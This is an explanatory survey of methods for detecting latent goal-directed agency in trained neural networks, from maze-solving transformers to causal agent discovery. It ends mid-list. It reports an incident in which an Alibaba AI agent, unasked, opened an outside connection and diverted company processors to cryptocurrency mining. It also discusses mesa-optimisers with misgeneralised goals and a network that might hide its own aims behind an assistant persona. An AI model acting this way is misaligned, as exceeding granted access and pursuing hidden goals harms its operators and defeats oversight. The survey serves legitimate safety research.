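# Latent agency in trained neural networks: how agents are identified inside sequence models, and what the findings show

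## What it means to find an agent inside a trained network

Latent agency is goal-directed structure in a trained neural network that its designers did not explicitly build in. Researchers look for it in networks trained only to predict well or only to play games well. They borrow much of their vocabulary from the philosophy of mind. Broadly defined, an agent is a system that selects its actions because of the outcomes they tend to bring about. It is hard to tell whether a network fits this definition, because behaviour that looks goal-directed can come from a mechanism that contains nothing like a goal.

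In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on mazes written as text. Each text listed which neighbouring squares connect, the starting square and the target, followed by the shortest path between them, square by square. The network, which they called jirpy, learned only to predict the next entry in such paths. The researchers then gave jirpy unfamiliar 6 × 6 mazes without the path and let it write one. Its path reached the target in 99.2% of the mazes, reached it without crossing a wall in 84.0%, and matched the shortest path exactly in 82.4%.

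Nobody programmed jirpy to solve mazes, yet its paths almost always reach the target square. But every path in the training data ended on the target, so a network with no goal could also score well on arrival just by learning to name the target before stopping. The results give this explanation some support. At least 15% of jirpy's paths must have reached the target while breaking the maze's rules on the way. A smaller network, hallway, whose training mazes had no forks, reached the target in 94.5% of the same mazes but kept to the corridors in only 37.5%. These results are not clear evidence against a goal, though, because nothing in the set-up stops a path from crossing a wall, and a system whose only goal was to reach the target would have no reason to go around one.

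### Predictors and policies

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so they change with every input.

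A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next item in a series from the items before it. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next item, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the item that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. During this kind of training, the network's predictions do not affect what comes next, because the sequence has already been recorded.

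To get a path from the trained network jirpy, the researchers added its most probable next item to the text and ran the network again, repeating this until it produced an end marker. Used this way, a predictor serves as a policy, a rule (possibly probabilistic) that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Jirpy's input also names the target, so it is a goal-conditioned policy, and changing the stated goal should change its behaviour.

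Reinforcement learning produces policies more directly. The network acts in an environment, and training makes actions that led to high reward more probable. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a maze, the state is the current square, the actions are the four directions, and a move succeeds unless a wall blocks it.

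*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to the history so far. The value of an action is the expected score now plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Suppose that an agent stands at a fork, with the exit three moves away to the left and a dead end one square deep to the right. With a score of 1 on reaching the exit, 0 elsewhere and a discount of 0.9 per move, going left is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Going right first adds two moves and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so a perfectly rational agent goes left.

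A formal description of an agent separates its goal, its knowledge of consequences and its choice between actions, but a trained network has only weights, none of them labeled as a goal. The training method doesn't settle whether a network contains an agent either. Ivanitskiy and colleagues class their maze task as offline reinforcement learning, which means learning to act from a fixed record, even though the model jirpy only made predictions.

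### Three stances towards one machine

One response is to ask whether attributing goals to a system helps predict it, instead of looking for the goal as an object inside it. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a machine's behavior, using a chess computer as its example. From the physical stance, one predicts the computer's move from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except for predicting breakdowns, such as what happens when the computer is unplugged. From the design stance, one ignores the physics, assumes that every part performs its function, and follows the program to find the move. From the intentional stance, one ignores the program too and expects the most reasonable move given the information and goals one attributes to the computer.

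We often use the intentional stance on animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain.

Dennett called a thing an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict its behaviour, and he treated the choice of stance as a practical one. Under his definition, ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer has to work, but the computer need not really have them. He later argued that the patterns the stance picks out are real. He also noticed that the stance can survive failed predictions, because we first revise our view of what the system knows or how it weighs its goals, and only then doubt its rationality. Jirpy's wall-crossings can be explained away like this, by supposing that it "did not know" about the wall.

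Testing the intentional stance therefore requires another description that might explain the system better. Orseau and colleagues go through three examples that Dennett had used. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than saying it "wants" to reach the ground, which leaves its parabolic path unexplained. For a thermostat, neither kind of description is better, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing system, plays at a high level without any look-ahead search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, so "it wants to win at go" is far shorter. This is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network, but it is not evidence that the network plans.

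The design stance is especially hard to apply to trained networks, because no programmer wrote the algorithm they run. Much of the research on networks' internals tries to recover a design after training.

### Where the agent might be

Attributing goals to a system requires first specifying which system is meant. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and focuses mostly on what counts as an entity. He argues that goal-directedness is visible only in a sequence of perceptions and actions over time, and that an observer can assemble this sequence only after deciding which entity the perceptions and actions belong to. With a trained network, there are at least three candidates for that entity.

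The agent might be the whole trained network, viewed as a single system that receives inputs and produces outputs. In the maze, this would mean that jirpy itself steers towards the target.

The agent might instead be a process inside the network, a part of the computation that represents possible futures and picks among them while the rest does other work. A researcher who holds this view of jirpy should be able to identify the layers where it compares routes.

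The agent might instead be something the network imitates. Jirpy's training data came from a program that finds shortest paths, and jirpy may produce output that looks like the program's without doing what the program does. Language models can imitate much more complex agents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting how a story continues requires modelling what its characters believe and want. In their example, a language model continues a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. The model has David write a lukewarm reference, but the network need not share David's goal. They call such a character a "persona", and treat the helpful assistant that users talk to as another.

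How much agency remains outside the assistant persona is an open question, and there are two opposing pictures. In one, called the masked shoggoth after a monster from horror fiction, the network has aims of its own and plays the assistant only to further them. In the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated character has aims. Both pictures can fit every ordinary conversation, so transcripts alone will not show which is correct.

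### The safety concern

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the worry about unintended agents its standard formulation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The learning algorithm that trains a network is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights, and they call it the base optimiser. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-optimiser is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, and they warn against picturing it as a subagent hidden inside the network.

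This definition concerns a system's internal process, so behaviour alone cannot satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer optimised it to do so, but the cap itself optimises nothing. Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what a system does, and concede that even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Jirpy's 99.2% is likewise evidence about its behavioural objective, but does not show that jirpy searches.

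They see two dangers in this. A network might become a powerful optimiser even though its programmers never intended it to, and its objective might differ from the one used in training. Their example is another maze, in which training rewards a network for reaching doors and every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then get the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the network may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. This is worse than ordinary failure because the network keeps its skill in the new setting but does not pursue the intended goal.

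The requirement of explicit search is the weakest part of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worry them. A network that went for red objects by well-tuned reflex would get the same result as one that searched for a way to reach them.

LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI it hopes will be safe by design, instead classifies agency by its origin. Its *Goals Without Authors* calls agency explicit when engineers wrap a model in a loop that keeps prompting it until a task is done, which makes the drive visible in the platform. Agency is implicit when goal-directed behaviour appears that the designers did not specify. LawZero traces implicit agency to both stages of a language model's training. The model first imitates text by people who have goals, and reinforcement learning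 then pushes it to act as a coherent agent. This definition does not require search, so a network can show implicit agency without being a mesa-optimiser. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also from LawZero, bases agency on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It treats each as a matter of degree, so whether a system is an agent need not have a yes-or-no answer.

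LawZero's leading example is an incident that researchers at Alibaba reported in December 2025. One of their AI agents opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The incident does not show which part of training, if any, produced a drive, and LawZero grants that the studies it relies on tend to find signs of implicit agency without identifying the source. LawZero also has a stake in the diagnosis because it is developing a predictor as an alternative. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues (2026) argue that such a predictor, suitably trained, could predict agents without being an agent itself.

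### Two questions for the evidence

Does describing the network as an agent let us predict anything that we couldn't predict from a simpler description? Does anything inside the network correspond to the description of it as an agent?

On the first, jirpy's record is mixed. In mazes with loops, which were outside its training distribution, it reached the target every time and stayed within the corridors in 87.1% of them, so it had learned more than a set of routes. But in the standard mazes, the goal description was weakest at the first step away from the start, where foresight ought to matter a good deal because jirpy has to choose a direction with no path behind it to continue. It got that step right 86.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a square picked at random from the path.

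The second question requires other tools, such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained one for each possible wall. Each probe multiplies the activations at a single position in the text by a learned list of numbers, adds up the products and predicts a wall if the total exceeds 0.5. Together, the probes could reconstruct most of the maze from that one position. A lack of information about the walls is therefore a poor explanation for jirpy's wall-crossings, although a probe cannot rule out that the information was present but unused.

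An intervention is a deliberate change to the environment or to a network's activations, made to see what else changes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) examined two maze-solving networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few recognisable features, and found features that stood for single connections between squares. Switching on the feature for a connection missing from the maze could make Terry write a path through the wall, as though the connection existed. The method was less dependable in Stan, where adding a connection at unrelated places in the text worked in 35% of cases.

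Spies and colleagues call what they found a world model, meaning a representation that preserves the structure of the environment and causally affects behaviour. A stricter usage reserves the term for information sufficient to predict how the environment changes under each action, and calls a record of the present situation alone a state representation. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) tests directly for a world model in the stricter sense by giving a network a maze and one action and asking for the resulting position. In a maze, a state representation and a strict world model differ little, because a map of the connections already determines which moves will succeed.

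Neither of them is a goal. A map can be used to reach any destination, and a network could use one at every step just to avoid writing an impossible move. To find an agent in Terry, someone would have to show how the map and the target together determine the choice at a fork, and that the choice changes when its consequences change.

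## Observed behaviour: does a goal predict it better than a mechanism?

We can compare a goal and a mechanism as explanations of the same behaviour if each assigns a probability to every action. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to decide between them. They describe a device by its input-output map, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They describe an agent by the function it optimises, and get its probabilities by working out which actions would serve that function in its environment. Every system can be described both ways, so the choice depends on how well each kind of description predicts the behaviour.

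### Agents against devices

The observer does not know which device or which goal to try, so the method averages over many of each. Call the averaged probability of the observed actions M_d for devices and M_g for agents. Both sides start with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Within each average, shorter descriptions can carry more weight. In the ideal version, which uses Solomonoff's prior, a device whose program is ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But a program can contain a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a planner of fixed length to the program, which weakens the contrast between the two. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the speed prior, which also penalises computing time. The agent description isn't penalised for the time spent planning, however,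 so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, giving them weight 2^−2ℓ. The behaviour doesn't determine the right penalty, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

Agents also make mistakes, so the method has to model them. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly among ties. With probability ε it takes one of the other actions, each equally likely however bad it is. If there are four directions and one best move, ε = 0.1 gives the best move a probability of 0.9 and each other move about 0.03. The observer does not know ε either, and averages over all its values from 0 to 1.

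Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They allowed one goal per balloon. Their devices react only to the type of cell straight ahead and to the last move, which makes 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so no network was involved. The table gives each description's penalty, which is −ln of the probability it assigned to the whole trajectory.

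| Trajectory | Device penalty | Agent penalty | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Changing target midway | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
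| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

A difference in penalties converts into odds. For the magenta balloon the difference is 6.85, so the odds favour the agent description by e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The odds are even higher for the roundabout route to the blue balloon, despite its 30 wasted steps, because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactions would get there.

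The trajectory with a change of target needed an extra assumption, that the agent may drop its goal for another with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without it, the agent penalty was 92.14 and the device explanation scored better. Allowing the goal to be revised after a failed prediction, as Dennett described, makes every trajectory that keeps to one goal less probable under the agent explanation.

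The device verdicts are less informative than they look. For the random trajectory, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but this means only that the device description fit less badly than the agent description. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have fit better than both, with a negative log-likelihood of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6. For the wall-following trajectory, Orseau and colleagues point out that one could say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that a simple turning rule explains its path without any wants. That is reasonable, but the experiment tested only the four balloons as goals, not wall avoidance.

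The agent verdicts have a similar weakness. None of the devices can register the triangle's position, so none can store a route. A device with a memorised path to the magenta balloon might have done much better.

### The gain over guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better the best model of an agent pursuing a given utility function predicts the observed decisions than a baseline of uniform guessing does.

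Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. It can tell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it goes one way or the other. Suppose utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

To turn the utility function into predictions, MacDermott and colleagues take every level of expected utility that some policy could attain, here anything from −1 to 1. At each level they pick the policy with the highest entropy, which means the most random policy that still earns that much. The idea is to assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. Including every level means that a clumsy agent can count as goal-directed too. For a single decision d in a situation s, these policies all have the form

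π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the decision and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the policy is uniform guessing. As β grows, the better options become more likely, and costly mistakes become rarer than cheap ones.

For this mouse, the model's probability of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The model predicts the mouse best when this probability is 0.8, which gives e^2β = 4 and β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, it is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, β goes to infinity, the model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

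With several decisions the gains add up:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ].

Here π is the observed policy, Π_U is the set of most-random policies for the utility function U, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The score is zero for uniform guessing and can't exceed the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so raw scores aren't comparable between tasks of different sizes. MacDermott and colleagues read the score as an amount of evidence. On that reading the perfect mouse's score of 0.69, or ln 2, is modest, because it means each move is only twice as probable under the goal as under guessing.

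Rescaling the utility does not change the result. If cheese is worth +2 and missing it −2, then β = ½ ln 2 produces the same 0.8, and the full set of candidate policies is unchanged. This improves on fixing β at 1, as researchers often do in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a utility function from behaviour. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utility would raise the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour and goal were the same.

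The scaling factor can also be negative. With β = −ln 2, the mouse goes to the cheese only 20% of the time, and it also scores 0.19. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and that reliable avoidance is no more accidental than reliable success. They also offer a signed version, in which any policy that does worse than random gets a negative score. Anyone worried about what a system is aiming at would surely want the signed version.

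In a chain of decisions, the value of a move depends on later moves, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It calculates each move's value assuming that later choices will be equally imperfect. It then raises β if the observed policy earns more than the model and lowers β if the policy earns less, until both earn the same.

### When the goal is unknown

If the analyst doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. These functions have to concern outcomes rather than actions, because every deterministic policy perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. In their experiments, MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to represent a utility function over squares of a grid, and trained it to make the observed policy as predictable as possible. Training may not find the best function,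 so the result is a lower bound.

The grid, CliffWorld, has 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff that runs along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment mixed a growing share of random moves into the policy. At ε = 0.1 the policy scored 2.4 against the true reward and 26.1 against the best utility function that the network found. At ε = 0.5 the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were below 0.1. The scores fell as expected, but the size of the drop is odd. An optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 against the true reward, so a small amount of randomness removes nearly all of the score. This is probably because β is set so that the model collects as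 much reward as the policy. A random step beside a cliff loses a lot of reward, so a policy that is right nine times out of ten collects little, and a model that collects equally little has to be close to random everywhere.

The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. As the goal widened, the score against the true reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is wide, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it, although this does not explain the slight rise at the last step. The score with an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 36. At four squares it was 35.4, nearly twice the score against the true reward, which the policy was built to maximise. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting only of those squares predicted its behaviour better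 than the true reward did.

This is an example of a problem that Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call granularity. They ask how anyone could distinguish a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or a player who wants to win from one who wants to win by a certain margin. In CliffWorld, MEG selects the narrower goal, which is not the goal that produced the policy.

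MEG can't always separate means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through intermediate ones, the decision's MEG score for the intermediate outcomes is at least as high as for the distant one. An agent pursuing an outcome next week must therefore also appear to pursue the outcomes tomorrow that lead to it. This makes long-range goals easier to detect early but harder to identify.

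### Comparing ways of making policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid fitting a particular goal. They compare ways of generating policies at random. The least goal-directed way is to pick an action for each state uniformly. A more goal-directed way is to draw a random reward function and then solve for a policy that is near-optimal for it. A further variant draws a sparse reward function, which gives reward in only a few places, on the theory that good policies for sparse rewards must look far ahead. The score of a policy π₀ is a ratio of likelihoods, for example

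G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward, then solve) / P(π₀ | random policy).

Nobody can enumerate all reward functions to compute the numerator, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train the classifier to predict which way produced each one. If it gives π₀ a probability c of coming from the goal-directed process, then by Bayes' rule G(π₀) = c / (1 − c), so a probability of 0.8 means a ratio of 4.

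One experiment used 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions. Half were solved for random sparse rewards, and the other half were given random policies. A classifier was trained to distinguish the two kinds of policy, and the most useful clue was whether a policy repeatedly stayed in the same state. Policies solved for a reward did this less and tended to pass through states with more exits, as earlier theoretical work on optimal policies had predicted. A neural network did no better on this task than logistic regression.

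The method depends heavily on structure in the environment. When Xu and Rivera made the transitions entirely random and drew 10,000 reward functions, no optimal policy occurred more than about three times. Optimal policies were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, so we would learn almost nothing about a policy from knowing that it was optimal for some reward function.

It is also hard to know whether the classifier has learned to detect goal-directedness. For a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers, Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, and classifiers separated the two groups well. They then took policies trained on the real taxi task and, in half of the states where a policy kept the taxi still, replaced its action with one that moved the taxi. The classifier trained to distinguish random-reward policies from random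 policies gave the damaged policies higher goal-directedness scores than the originals, although the damage should have lowered them. Xu and Rivera found this surprising and called these tests inconclusive. A plausible explanation is that the classifier was mostly detecting movement.

### The rock in the pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidental optimum for an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but nobody would call it an agent. The paper's own definition excludes the rock because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper adds that in simple settings, such as a single choice between two options, every policy already has such a short description that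 referring to a goal could not shorten it.

Working through the formulas from the balloon experiment supports the objection about simple choices. Suppose a system faces the same two options T times in an unchanging situation and takes the better option k times. The device formula and the agent formula both reduce to 1/((T + 1) · C(T, k)), where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k trials out of T. The probability that the system is an agent therefore stays at one half, whatever the system does and however long the observer watches.

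Behaviour begins to favour a goal over a mechanism when the same goal calls for different actions in different situations. If the cheese is on the left in ten trials and on the right in ten, and the mouse finds it every time, the device description treats the response to each side as a separate unknown and assigns the record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The goal description has one unknown for both sides and assigns the record a probability of 1/21. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore rises to about 0.85.

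Orseau and colleagues' method need not misclassify the rock, because the rock does the same thing in all circumstances. With weights based on description length, "stay where you are" is about as short as a device can get, so it should beat any goal that mentions water and pipes. But the method then gets the right answer because the rock's behaviour is simple to describe, which has little to do with the pipe. The weighting would not help with behaviour that is optimal for some goal by accident but needs a long description.

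MEG does worse, because its score depends on how the analyst describes the rock. If the rock could have had any of ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, and the analyst treats size as a decision, then the rock's size is the only optimal choice. It gets the maximum score, ln 10 = 2.30, which is more than three times the perfect mouse's score. If the analyst instead says that the same rock could only ever have been the size it is, there is one option and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the choice of variables and how finely they are divided can change the score, and say that MEG measures the evidence those variables provide. They suggest that using altered environments, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help MEG separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

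Luck is also much less likely to explain a long run of good choices than a single one. The chance of guessing the best of four moves twenty times in a row is about one in a trillion. MEG can therefore rule out luck in long tasks, but luck was already an unlikely explanation for a trained network, because training selects for good performance. The more serious alternative is a fixed routine learned in training, and MEG doesn't compare a goal with that. A mouse that always turns right, in a corridor where the cheese is always on the right, scores the full 0.69 whether or not it wants the cheese. Of the two measures, only Orseau and colleagues' compares a goal with a mechanism, and its result depends on which mechanisms the analyst included.

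Rajcic and Søgaard raise different cases, in which the agent's choice makes no difference. A mouse looks for cheese where there is none, a stone craves cheese but can't move, and a mouse seeks a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. Random and optimal behaviour are then the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever the decision cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they are less sure about the black hole, because one can argue over what "affect" means. The definition of the score still seems to settle the black hole case. If every policy earns the same expected utility, the most random policy that earns it is uniform guessing, so the gain over guessing is zero for any agent. The mouse may still want to reach the black hole, but its behaviour can't provide evidence of that.

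Their two-mouse case is harder to answer. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the analyst has to model how each reasons about the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

### From small grids to large networks

Orseau and colleagues scored trajectories that they had made by hand, and MacDermott and colleagues scored policies in a 40-square grid. Neither paper computes its score for a large network. Computing MEG requires being able to run many policies in the environment, which MacDermott and colleagues expect may be intractable in large environments. Scoring language models raises a further problem because their actions are text, and a model that always gives the same answer is trivially perfect at producing that answer. The same would be true of jirpy, the maze-solving network, if an analyst scored it on the squares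 it writes down. The analyst would have to decide what outcome beyond the text its paths are supposed to bring about.

Xu and Rivera did run an experiment on a large network, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, but they did not measure its behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of the model on mathematics problems, applying the training penalty either to every token (a word or part of a word) or to one random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to tell from a copy's activations which way it had been fine-tuned. On models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, the classifier ranked those trained on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token. This is decent evidence that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace. It bears on goal-directedness only if a penalty on one token in a text is like a reward in one corner of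 a maze. Xu and Rivera present this only as an analogy, and it is a loose one, because the model is still learning to predict text and it is not obvious why a less frequent penalty would lead it to plan ahead.

Researchers have calculated other behavioural scores for language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in a grid with optimal ones, and finds that the share of optimal moves falls as the grid gets larger or more cluttered. This result alone doesn't show whether the model pursues the goal less in harder grids or is less able to reach it. MEG has the same difficulty with the 0.8 mouse, which might have a weak preference for cheese or a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal pursuit from ability by estimating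 a model's relevant capabilities and comparing its performance with what those capabilities would allow. Random performance scores 0 and full use of the capabilities scores 1, so a model that is bad at measuring blocks can build a mediocre tower and still score 1. This is closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal, but it assumes that the task is the model's goal and doesn't test whether a simpler mechanism would predict the behaviour just as well.

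## Changed consequences: does the system adapt?

A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that always turns right behave identically if the cheese is always on the right. Moving the cheese separates them, if the mouse that wants cheese has a chance to find out that it has moved. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

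The definition does not require the analyst to know beforehand who is making decisions or what their goals are. It also works for a single choice between two options, where comparing description lengths does not help.

### Causal models with mechanisms

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables and some random noise. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from W to V if V's equation depends on W. An intervention, written do(Y = y), replaces Y's equation with the constant y and leaves the other equations unchanged.

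Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not, which gives the graph D → X → U. The chance of success from going right is

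pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and from going left it is 0.30. If q falls to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that adapts will now go left, and one that always turns right will succeed only 30% of the time.

The graph D → X → U cannot represent a change in p or q, so Kenton and colleagues add a second layer. They call D, X and U object-level variables, and give each one a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its object-level parents. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is the distribution of the cheese, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Changing the ice does not move the cheese, but the mouse's decision rule may depend on both. Kenton and colleagues therefore drop the usual assumption in causal modelling that mechanisms are independent of each other. They allow arrows between mechanisms and use those arrows to look for agents.

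The timing of an intervention matters. Suppose the mouse has learned to go right, and the experimenter puts the cheese on the left for one trial without warning. The mouse still goes right, but this is not evidence against its wanting cheese. This is a post-policy intervention, which changes an object-level variable after the mouse has settled on its rule. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism and lets the mouse take the change into account. In practice, the experimenter could change the cheese's distribution for all later trials, wait until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then measure the new rule. Measuring it exactly would take infinitely many trials.

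### From experiments to agents

The procedure tests whether W directly affects V by varying W while holding every other variable fixed, including the mechanisms. If the distribution of V changes under at least one setting of the other variables, the procedure draws an arrow from W to V. The mouse model has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

The choice of settings makes a difference, as a few cases show:

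| Chance that position matches choice (p) | Chance that cheese is on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If the ice is made a little worse, at p = 0.60, the mouse gets less cheese but has no reason to change direction. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the ice doesn't matter. An experimenter who tried only these settings would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

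The full set of tests finds two arrows into the decision rule, X̃ → D̃ from the ice and Ũ → D̃ from the cheese. The mouse presumably cares where it ends up only because of the cheese. To check this, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese half the time wherever it lands. If so, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, and the arrow from the ice disappears. The arrow from the cheese remains under the same kind of test, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut.

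The experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, for example by putting the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse acts to get cheese, it should then stop changing its rule when the cheese moves. If the rule still changes, something other than the consequences of the choice is causing the change. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow W̃ → Ṽ terminal if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W's effects are cut, but not when V's effects are cut.

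We can now identify the agents from the graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Any other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

The graph shows that cheese matters to the mouse's choice, but not whether the mouse likes cheese. The tests record only whether the mouse's decision rule changes, so a mouse that fled from cheese would produce the same graph.

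The procedure can also find more agents than expected. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If actions start to affect the environment differently, the critic needs different predictions to stay accurate, but the actor's best rule stays the same as long as the critic's rule is held fixed. The procedure therefore finds two agents, a critic that pursues accurate predictions and an actor that pursues high predicted reward. An analyst who leaves out the critic's variables gets a graph with one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate, at different levels of detail.

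### What the correctness proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true decisions, utilities and agents of any system that meets five assumptions:

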